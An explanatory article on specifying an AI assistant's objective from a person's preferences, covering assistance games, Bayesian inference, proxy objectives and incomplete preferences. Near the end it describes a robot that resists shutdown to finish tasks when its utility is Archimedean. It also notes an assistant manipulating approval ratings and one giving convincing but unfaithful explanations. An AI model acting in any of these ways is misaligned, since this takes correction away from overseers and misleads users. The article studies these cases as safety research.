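# Specifying an AI objective from a person's preferences and the AI's model of them

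## The objective and its parts

An AI assistant acts on behalf of a person, whom researchers often call the principal. Whether it books flights, tidies a kitchen or writes software, it needs an objective, meaning a rule for telling better outcomes from worse ones. A designer can write that rule in advance, or have the system pursue whatever the person wants and estimate what that is from what the person says and does. The second kind of objective depends on both the person's real preferences and the system's model of them.

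"Joint-utility objective" is a convenient name for an objective specified from a person's preferences and the AI's model of them, but "joint utility" has no single standard definition. Researchers have combined the preferences and the model in at least three ways, and an assistant can behave quite differently depending on which one its designer picked.

### Why not write the goal down

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener made the same point about a machine that learns strategy from war games. It learns to win by the rules of those games, and if the rules differ from what the country wants, it may win on points while sacrificing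 the country's survival. He doubted that people could step in, because machines act faster than their operators can understand what is happening.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning that, where we cannot interfere effectively, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper also cites King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook example of a vacuum robot whose designer rewards it for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly.

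These fables and toy cases don't show how often real goals go wrong, but they share a mechanism. A system that maximises a number gives no weight to anything the number leaves out, and designers can easily leave things out. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that a designer must specify what a system should do and also a much larger set of preferences about what it should not do, most of which nobody thinks to mention because the world already satisfies them. In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to say that it should not walk through the vase on the way.

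A machine might learn what Alice wants by watching her. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), takes a record of someone's actions and infers the reward function, a score for each step, that those actions would maximise. It is naive to have a robot adopt the inferred reward as its own, because a robot that observes a person's desire for coffee in the morning will then try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink coffee. He would like the robot to make the coffee while the person is washing. He considers the flaw minor, and the fix is simple. The assistant keeps one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the person, and gets better at it as it learns what the person's reward is.

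Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, condensed the approach into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what they are; and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. The first principle concerns the real preferences, and the other two concern the machine's model of them.

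### Utility, belief and Bayes' rule

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states that this is possible when the preferences are complete (of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same constant to each, gives a utility function that represents the same preferences.

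*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a small numerical example. An assistant must book Alice one of four flights, which cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheaper ones. Her statement suggests a utility function that subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, while her past choices suggest one that subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

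| Flight | Utility if time matters most | Utility if money matters most | Average at 50% and 50% | Average at 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −69.2 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −42.2 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −30.4 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −30.8 |

The assistant's belief is the pair of probabilities it gives to the two candidates. With no reason to favour either, it might start at 50% each, and this starting belief is called the prior. The average column shows the sum of each flight's utilities, weighted by the probability of each candidate. The $2 flight has the highest average, although neither version of Alice would rank it first.

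Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the belief. The new probability of a candidate is proportional to its old probability times the chance, if that candidate were true, of seeing what the assistant saw:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(action | θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

Here θ (theta) labels the candidate, b is the belief before, and b′ is the belief after, called the posterior. Suppose Alice pays extra for a fast train, and the assistant assumes that a time-minded Alice would do so 80% of the time and a money-minded one 20%. Multiplying the prior belief in each candidate by these probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum gives a belief of 80% in the time-minded Alice and 20% in the money-minded one, and the assistant switches to the $6 flight. If Alice pays extra for a fast train again, the belief in the time-minded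 Alice rises to about 94%, and the assistant books the one-hour flight.

That result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is a behaviour model, which gives the 80% and the 20% by assuming how likely each action is under each candidate. Most researchers use a formula in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The second is that the two columns share a scale, which the average requires. Doubling every number in the first column would not change the preferences of the Alice it describes, but at 50–50 it would switch the booking from the $2 flight to the $6 one.

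Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the assistant asked Alice before it booked anything.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model, the hidden-goal model, that already had most of these parts. In it, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and on its turn the assistant may help or do nothing. Its objective is the expected total reward of the episode from the person's point of view. The person, though, follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The rule need not be a good one, and the model treats it as part of the environment.

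Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the simplest kind of assistance game. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and value of θ, which now stands for the person's preferences. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the probabilities of the draw. At each step, both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. Because the person can anticipate the assistant's behavior, she may have reason to teach it as well as do her task.

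Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the objective of the game like this:

J(π_H, π_R) = E [ Σ_t γ^t · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

R is the reward for a single step. It depends on the state s, the person's action a_H and the assistant's action a_R at time t, and θ determines how much reward each combination of these gives. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less, and Σ adds up the discounted rewards from all the steps. E is the average over chance events in the world and over θ. The two π's are policies, the rules by which the person and the assistant choose their actions. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest J.

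In this formula, the θ inside R represents the person's true preferences and determines the reward at each step. The assistant can't observe θ or the rewards, so it has to evaluate actions using its belief over θ, which is its model of the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and this belief, not the rest of the history.

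In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the person's reward and nothing else, so "joint" does not mean a sum of the person's utility and a separate utility for the machine. The payoff includes no bonus for learning, but the assistant still has reason to learn about θ because knowing it helps the assistant get more reward for the person.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper gives a worked example that shows every part of the objective. A person needs office supplies. Her θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She acts first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The assistant then acts once, on its own, and can make 90 of either item or 50 of each.

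1. The candidate preferences are all values of θ from 0 to 1. If she also cares about the colour of the paperclips, no candidate can represent that.
2. The prior spreads the belief evenly over this range.
3. The behaviour model links her action to her θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simply posit one: she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher.
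4. She makes two staples, the action (0, 2). Bayes' rule eliminates every θ that would have led to a different action, which leaves a posterior uniform on [0, 1/3).
5. The average of θ over that interval is 1/6.
6. Maximisation comes next. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 5/6 × 90 = 75, the mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The assistant makes 90 staples.
7. Last comes the effect on the person. Here she ends up with a lot of staples and the game stops. In a longer game her next action would respond to what the assistant had done. The definition keeps θ static, however, so the assistant can change what she has and what she does but never what she wants. Outside the model nothing guarantees this.

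Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that replacing the whole distribution over θ with its mean, 1/6, is optimal when the assistant will get no more evidence. The payoff is linear in θ, so the average payoff over all the candidates equals the payoff at the average candidate.

The optimal batch is the best on average given the assistant's belief about θ. How likely it is to be best for the person's actual θ depends on what she made. After she made two staples, 90 staples are certain to be the best batch, because they are best for any θ below 4/9 and every θ still possible is in that range. If she had made one of each instead, the posterior would run from 1/3 to 2/3 with a mean of 1/2, and the assistant would make the mixed batch. That batch is best only for θ between 4/9 and 5/9, a third of the interval. For a person at θ = 0.35, the mixed batch is worth 50, while 90 staples would have been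 worth 58.5.

The assistant's model of the person's behaviour matters too. Someone who makes whatever is worth most to her, without considering the assistant, makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. If the assistant assumes she behaves this way, it learns less from the same two staples. It can infer only that θ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. It still makes 90 staples, but this is now the wrong choice if θ is between 4/9 and 1/2.

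### When more evidence can still arrive

In the office-supply example, the assistant's uncertainty reduces to an average because it acts once and learns nothing afterwards. Most assistants don't work under that condition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that an assistant that can keep learning has to balance earning reward now, finding out more about the person's preferences, and staying able to pursue the true ones once it knows them. It can't do all the learning first, and they note that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

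Averaging over its whole belief about the person's goal also lets an assistant start helping earlier than if it pursued only the most likely goal, because it can take actions that serve many of the possible goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) reports that most earlier systems for shared control of robots pursued the most likely goal, and so gave no help until they were confident of it.

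*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two rules for choosing actions in a grid game of doors, keys and gems. One takes the action with the lowest average cost over all the inferred goals. The other pursues one goal drawn at random, in proportion to its probability. In problems where the fastest route to the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, averaging kept both within reach, and the random draw was less safe. But averaging depends on the inferences about the goal, and it failed in the one problem of this type where they were inaccurate. In that problem, the random draw sometimes helped the person by luck.

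Solving an assistance game exactly is also computationally demanding, because it requires planning over every belief that the assistant might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this intractable in general, but they avoid the problem for a special class of games in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal completely. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with many rounds, in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only the human's actions. Its algorithms run in reasonable time and approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable.

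Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He said that building a present-day system as the solution to one would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk from AI, because current inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a very capable system would need to.

### Three ways to combine preferences and model

The assistance game connects the person's preferences and the AI's model of them through a single payoff that only the person knows. The model only estimates this payoff, so better evidence changes the estimate but not the payoff itself. Some systems depart slightly from this. The household helper in *NOPA* (2023) maximises the probability that the person's inferred goal is met, minus a penalty for the helper's own action, so it may not act when its chance of being useful is small.

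A designer can instead add up what the person asked for and what the system has inferred. Shah and colleagues do this for Alice and the vase. Their algorithm looks at the room as the robot finds it and asks which preferences would have led Alice, who has been living there, to leave it in that state. An intact vase in a spot where she could easily have knocked it over suggests that she cares about vases. The robot then optimises

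θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

where θ_spec is the instruction (go to the purple door), θ_Alice is the inferred part and λ is a weight that the researchers tune. In their test the robot reached the door and left the vase whole. In another room the vase stood far from any path that Alice would have taken. Its survival carried no information, the inferred weight came out near zero, and the robot broke it.

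The two terms of this sum tend to conflict, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because preferences inferred from the present state of a room usually favour keeping it as it is, while an instruction usually asks for some change. In an assistance game, the instruction would be one more piece of evidence about θ. In the sum, following the instruction has value of its own, and λ sets how many broken vases the robot will accept for a quicker trip to the door. No fact about Alice determines λ. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell her about the conflict and ask.

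Bayes' rule can combine stated and inferred wishes as evidence, as long as the model behind each source is right. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. Suppose that, under the model of her speech, a cake-lover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking for toast, and that, under the model of her eating, a toast-lover has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing cake so reliably. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then yields a 99% probability that she prefers cake. But both explanations were very improbable, which strongly suggests that one of the models is wrong. Maybe she asked for toast to impress her friends, or maybe she wants to eat healthily and keeps giving in. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that in such a case the assistant should fall back on a broader belief that allows for both possibilities and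 for trade-offs in between.

The objective can also be the person's approval, a judgement they make after the assistant has acted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs or pick the better of two, and training steers the system towards outputs that people approve of. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this signal an imperfect and often problematic proxy because it tends to leave out later consequences. For example, Alice may well approve of a $1 ticket on the day of booking but feel differently in the eighth hour of the flight.

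Approval also differs from θ because the assistant can influence it directly. A message that gives the price and omits the duration would raise the chance of a thumbs-up without helping Alice. Hibbard describes the general problem as an AI system corrupting the source of its own reward. He proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at a different time. Here, that could mean asking what Alice would have thought of the nine-hour flight before the assistant wrote to her about it.

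## What the candidate preferences can express

Bayes' rule divides probability among the candidate utility functions that a designer has supplied. A utility function outside that set starts with a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. An assistant that watches someone for years can work out which candidate fits her best, but Bayes' rule gives it no way to find out that none of them fits.

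In the flight example, the time-minded candidate takes off 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and the money-minded candidate does the reverse. Suppose Alice now travels with a dog. She turns down a two-hour flight for $6 and takes a five-hour flight for $9, because only that airline allows the dog in the cabin. Her choice takes three hours longer and costs $3 more, so it scores 30 points worse than the alternative under both candidates (27 + 3 for the time-minded one, 3 + 27 for the money-minded one). Both therefore make her choice equally improbable. Updating by Bayes' rule depends only on how well the candidates predicted the choice relative to each other, so a 50–50 belief stays at 50–50. The assistant will keep recommending flights that don't take dogs. Averaging over its uncertainty won't help, because neither candidate includes a preference about the dog, so no weighted average of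 them does.

A larger set of candidates can express more preferences, but it can also make them harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the usual step-by-step reward function can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because the reward depends only on the current state and action, while keeping a promise depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express this wish. But if the designer allows every such function, one of them will fit whatever the person did by giving a score of 1 to exactly that history. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or she may have wanted precisely that sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits perfectly but doesn't help the assistant decide what to buy next week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest formats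 in between, such as temporal logics, which state conditions on the order of events and still have enough structure for a system to learn them from behaviour. Any set small enough to learn from will leave something out, so it matters how much harm an omission can do.

### What happens to an attribute nobody mentions

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this using a model where the world has several attributes and the person wants more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so a constraint that rises with every attribute determines which states are possible. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that proxy as far as it can.

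If the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this isn't surprising and may not even be bad, depending on how low the floor is and what the person gets in exchange. Their example is a content recommender with four valued attributes (ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). The designers include only the first two in the proxy. The person's total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops. Whichever two attributes the designers pick, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

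An example with two attributes shows why. Suppose the person values ad revenue and community well-being equally, so her utility is the sum of their levels. Level 0 of either uses 1 unit of a shared budget, and each further level doubles the amount used, so level 3 uses 8 units. The budget is 16 units, and the proxy is ad revenue alone.

| Ad revenue (the proxy) | Community well-being | Person's utility |
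|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 2 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 2 | 5.58 |
| 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
| 3.9999 | −10 | −6.00 |

The robot starts in the top row and works downwards. At first the person gains, because well-being is at a level where a small cut frees a lot of budget. She is best off when both well-being and ad revenue are at 3. After that she loses, and over the last two rows ad revenue rises by less than a tenth of a level while well-being drops by ten levels. Ad revenue can never reach 4, which would take the whole budget, but the robot can always take a little more of the budget from well-being.

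The outcome depends on how low well-being can fall. If it can't fall below 2, the robot stops at a utility of 5.58 and the person is better off than when it started. With a floor of 0, she finishes at 3.91, which is worse. If the floor is low enough, her loss can be arbitrarily large.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version, on the condition that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below that level if the floor is low enough. If the condition fails, a robot can pursue at least one proxy indefinitely while the person keeps returning to some fixed level of utility.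 For example, if each additional unit of either attribute always took one unit of resources, the robot could trade well-being for ad revenue forever without changing her total utility. The damage comes from attributes that take more resources to increase, or matter less to her, the more of them she has.

Those features are fairly common in real life, but the theorem describes where the process ends if nobody stops it. If someone switches the recommender off after the third row, it has only done good. The proof also assumes a single fixed proxy, whereas an assistant in an assistance game has a belief over many candidates. That difference won't protect the person if all the candidates omit the same attribute, because their average omits it too and the theorem then applies to the average. The loss occurs even though the robot in the example measures ad revenue perfectly, so it is a separate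 problem from maximising an estimate that contains errors.

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the attributes it includes as the person would. In the example, the robot would have to hold well-being at 3.81, and since the budget is already spent, it could do nothing. The person cannot fall below 4.81 but also cannot reach 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of unlisted attributes.

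The other remedy lets the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, her best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. So the proof assumes an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires. She can then name whichever attributes currently give her the most for the resources they use, let the robot run briefly, and choose again. In the top row of the table, a small increase in ad revenue uses a seventh of the resources that an equal increase in well-being would, so she asks for ad revenue, and she switches the robot off when both reach 3. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with her reactions and leaves her free to change the proxy. Combining the two remedies gets her to the best possible state in general, but requires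 the demanding assumptions behind both.

### Matching the assistant's concepts to the person's

In the interactive remedy, the person sees the whole state of the world each time she revises the proxy. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains what goes wrong when she can't. Suppose an AI system asks someone to rank two possible worlds based on pictures of them, and in one world a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the system already considers the genocide important enough to point out, she probably won't notice it in the pictures. If she misses it, she will rank the two worlds about the same, even though she would much prefer the one without the genocide.

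Wentworth's explanation is that human values depend on latent variables, which a person infers as part of her picture of the world and doesn't observe directly. She cares whether people are being killed, and the photographs are only evidence about that. Her ranking therefore gives the system her estimate of how good each world is. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes that an AI system relying on such rankings alone would optimise people's estimates of their values, and so would treat suffering nobody can see as acceptable.

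To aim at what she actually cares about, the assistant needs something in its own world model that corresponds to her concept, and it may have nothing of the kind. A system could track population figures, troop movements and satellite images in great detail without any single variable matching what she means by genocide. Someone would then have to work out which combination of its variables does. In other cases, nobody can collect the relevant data. *the pointers problem distilled* gives as examples another person's inner experience of happiness and the condition of beings that we don't know exist.

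In the case of Alice's dog, the designer never thought of dogs, and adding one more candidate would fix the omission. Here, the person may have said clearly that she opposes genocide, and the assistant's model may contain all the facts that make up one, but nothing connects her statement to those facts. More rankings of the same kind of pictures won't supply the connection, because she would rank them the same way whether she cared about the killing or its visible signs.

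An objective that matches what people want can stop matching it later. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an AI system that learns to value transparency when this means giving clear explanations of its reasoning. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Its original training can't determine whether people meant clear explanations or faithful ones, because nobody had needed to distinguish them.

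### Noticing that no candidate fits

Alice's choice of the slow, expensive flight did contain a warning. Both candidates gave it a low probability, and the assistant lost this information when Bayes' rule rescaled the two numbers to add up to 100%. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give a robot a way to keep it. They start from the usual exponential behaviour model:

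P(action | θ, β) is proportional to exp( β · U_θ(action) )

U_θ is the utility of the action under candidate θ, and β measures how closely the person's actions follow that utility. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she chooses the best action more reliably. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with θ, so the robot holds a joint belief over both. If β is low for every θ the robot considers, none of its candidates explains the person's actions.

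Suppose Alice's assistant starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0. The chance that she picks a flight 30 points worse than the only alternative is about 5% if β is 0.1 and 50% if β is 0. After she picks one such flight, the probability that β is 0 rises to 91%, and after a second it rises to 99%. The assistant still doesn't know about the dog, but its belief now reflects that price and duration don't account for her choices.

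In the paper's motivating scenario, a robot arm is carrying a cup. The person wants the arm to keep cups close to the table and pushes it downwards, but the robot's candidates involve the table only for avoiding collisions. With β fixed, the robot would treat the push as evidence for whichever candidate explained it slightly better, and could change its behaviour in a way she never asked for. When the robot estimates β as well, it arrives at a low value and infers little from the push, because an action that is close to random carries little evidence about θ. Bobu and colleagues apply the method to demonstrations and to physical corrections of a robot arm with seven joints.

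The robot no longer misreads the push, which is an improvement, but its arm still isn't moving closer to the table. The method can detect that the candidate preferences leave something out, but it can't add what is missing. Whether the robot should simply obey a push it can't explain is a question about deference. Bobu and colleagues suggest that robots should ask for more varied input and show people what they have learned, so that the robot and the person can work out together what is missing.

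A low β is also ambiguous, because it fits a careless or clumsy person as well as it fits one who has a reason the robot can't represent. The robot can also make the opposite mistake, which Bobu and colleagues regard as the more fundamental limitation. If a person wants something that no candidate includes, but one candidate explains her input fairly well, the robot attributes the difference to slight noise. A richer set of candidates makes this more likely, since it will nearly always contain something that fits a single push. Only a lot of further input can show that no one candidate fits all of it. Their experiments covered motion planning with small sets of candidates, so they leave open how well the method would work for an assistant whose candidates cover most of what people care about.

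### Whether there is a utility function to find

All of this assumes that the person has a utility function, even if the assistant's set of candidates doesn't include it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this assumption. A utility function requires complete preferences, but they argue that people's values are sometimes so different in kind that they can't be compared on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them.

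A person who can't rank moving against staying may not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra $1,000 for staying would settle the matter, but many people would still be torn. Such a person prefers staying with the $1,000 to staying without it, but can't rank either against moving. A utility function can't represent these preferences, because it gives each option a number and ranks the options by those numbers. If moving has the same number as staying without the money, then staying with the money ranks above moving. If those two numbers differ, then moving ranks either above or below staying without the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

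I see no need to call the gap in the woman's preferences itself a mistake, because she can avoid being exploited through it. The classic argument that such people are irrational, and that an assistant should help them towards a complete ranking, is the money pump. Suppose she holds the option of staying with $1,000. She has nothing against swapping it for moving, and then nothing against swapping moving for staying without the money, which leaves her $1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following work by Thornley and by Petersen, that she can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second trade, so only someone who forgets or ignores her earlier options can be exploited this way.

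Spizzirri makes a stronger claim, taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that liberty, equality, justice, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for an assistant to discover. Assistance games let the assistant be unsure which utility function a person has, but they can't represent uncertainty about whether she has one at all. The missing candidate here is the possibility that she has none, which has a probability of zero from the outset because every candidate is a utility function.

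A designer could respond by keeping several objectives separate and discarding an option only if another option beats it on all of them. Spizzirri accepts that this represents plural values better, but argues that it only postpones the difficulty. The system must eventually act, and to pick one of the remaining options it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. The objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong for a single decision. If neither option is better for the person, picking either one doesn't go against her preferences. The objection is stronger when a system makes the same pick for millions of people, or steers someone towards a career before she has formed a view, a worry that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise.

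Both papers accept that a fixed objective can be adequate for some uses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people are usually willing to trade their values off in narrow contexts such as grocery shopping, travel planning and maths homework, so a single utility function may work perfectly well for Alice's flights. They also allow that uncertainty about the utility function might be enough to make a more general system safe. Spizzirri considers fixed specifications often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and doesn't claim to have proved that no fixed specification could ever work. His argument also depends on Berlin being right that the values themselves conflict, since a person who hasn't made up her mind yet would leave the same gaps in her choices.

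### A standard for good assistance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which requires knowing about the user's preferences. A good assistant, on their account, doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

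They argue that current training already works somewhat like this. People who rate a language model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and their ratings express a standard for answers more than what they want for their own lives. Developers could extend the approach by training assistants on people's judgements about what good assistance looks like.

The woman deciding whether to emigrate would be better off with an assistant of this kind than with one that had averaged her preferences into a single preference for moving. But the proposal still requires estimation. The assistant has to learn each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, and it must also learn the standard and recognise which choices are hard. A standard learned from human judgements can omit things, and its terms need translating just as "genocide" does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues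 also don't offer a definitive list of criteria, which they think society will have to settle collectively.

### Keeping the framework with several utilities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) try to repair the assistance game while keeping its basic framework. When developers collect data by asking someone to compare two answers from a language model, she usually has to pick one and can't reply that she is unable to compare them. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she has two utilities and makes the forced choice by weighting them, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next.

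Suppose a person judges options by a weighted average of two utilities, and option X beats option Y by 6 points on the first but loses by 5 on the second. X wins narrowly with equal weights but loses when the weight on the first utility drops below 5/11, or about 45%. If that weight typically strays from 50% by about 5 percentage points, she will pick X about 82% of the time and Y the other 18%. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will treat the 18% as errors, although she has made none. This affects safety because a robot has less reason to let a person decide if it believes that she often chooses badly. In one model, a robot that believes she is error-prone and has no uncertainty about her utility never does best by deferring to her.

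Benavoli and colleagues let the person answer that two options are incomparable, and have the robot learn a list of utilities instead of a single number. The robot prefers one action to another only if it is better on every utility in the list. They prove that if the person chooses rationally, no other action beats deferring to her in this sense. In a simulation, they recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

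That is weaker than proving that deferring is best. When two actions are each better on a different utility, Spizzirri expects a hidden weighting to return. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the weighting by accepting that the robot then remains undecided and takes no action. They expect a robot learning several utilities to be more uncertain and so to defer more often, which would leave many of these cases to the person, who may not be able to decide either.

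Their other change concerns values that no amount of something else should outweigh. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. For example, a robot might get a 25-point bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down and up to 10 points for each task it completes. It does better to obey with two tasks left, but with three it can do better by blocking the shutdown and finishing them. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer rank outcomes that include the bonus by the tasks completed, because infinity plus 5 is no bigger than infinity plus 3.

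Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of the tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then justify resisting shutdown, but the robot can still tell a good result from a poor one.

Absolute priority works badly for vaguer rules. Driving always carries some small risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to drive to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by keeping a qualified pilot on board in case the autopilot turns off. They also doubt that a robot would reliably learn the priority from examples of people's choices, and think it more sensible to build the layers in and learn only the utilities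 for the tasks, which makes the top layer of the objective a rule that a designer writes in advance.

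## Errors in the model of how people act

An assistant can become confident in the wrong preferences even when the person's real preferences are among the candidates it considers. If its model of how she acts is wrong, it can observe her actions accurately and still misinterpret them, and watching her for longer may only make it more confident in the wrong interpretation.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three behaviour models that researchers use most. The simplest assumes that the person always takes the best action. Another, maximum causal entropy, assumes that she balances reward against keeping her actions as random as possible. The third is Boltzmann rationality, the exponential model that Bobu and colleagues used for their robot arm. Written out with the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 100%, it is

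P(a | θ) = exp( β · Q_θ(a) ) ÷ (the sum of exp( β · Q_θ(a′) ) over every action a′ she could have taken)

Q_θ(a) is the value of action a under candidate θ, including the action's later consequences. Skalse and Abate note that real human data differ observably from data generated with these standard models, and they expect any behaviour model to be somewhat wrong outside narrow domains.

Alice's flights show how much the assistant's inference depends on β. Suppose only two flights have seats left, the five-hour one for $2 and the two-hour one for $6, and she takes the $6 one. Her choice scores 23 points above the alternative under the time-minded candidate and 33 points below it under the money-minded one. The assistant initially treats the two candidates as equally likely.

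| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of her choice if time matters most | 56% | 91% |
| Chance of her choice if money matters most | 42% | 4% |
| New belief that time matters most | 57% | 96% |
| Next booking, with all four flights available | $2, 5 hours | $9, 1 hour |

With the lower β, the assistant treats her choice as weak evidence and keeps booking the cheap flight. With the higher β, it books the most expensive flight on the list after a single choice. The assistant can't tell from her choice alone which β is right.

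### People who know they are being watched

Researchers usually apply the Boltzmann formula as if the person were acting only for herself, but in an assistance game she may have reason to teach the AI.

In the office-supply game, a person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better than paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the assistant makes 90 more, which are worth 45.9, and if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore gives her 0.02 less from her own items but 4.1 more from the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best joint solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554), instead of only when it is exactly 0.5.

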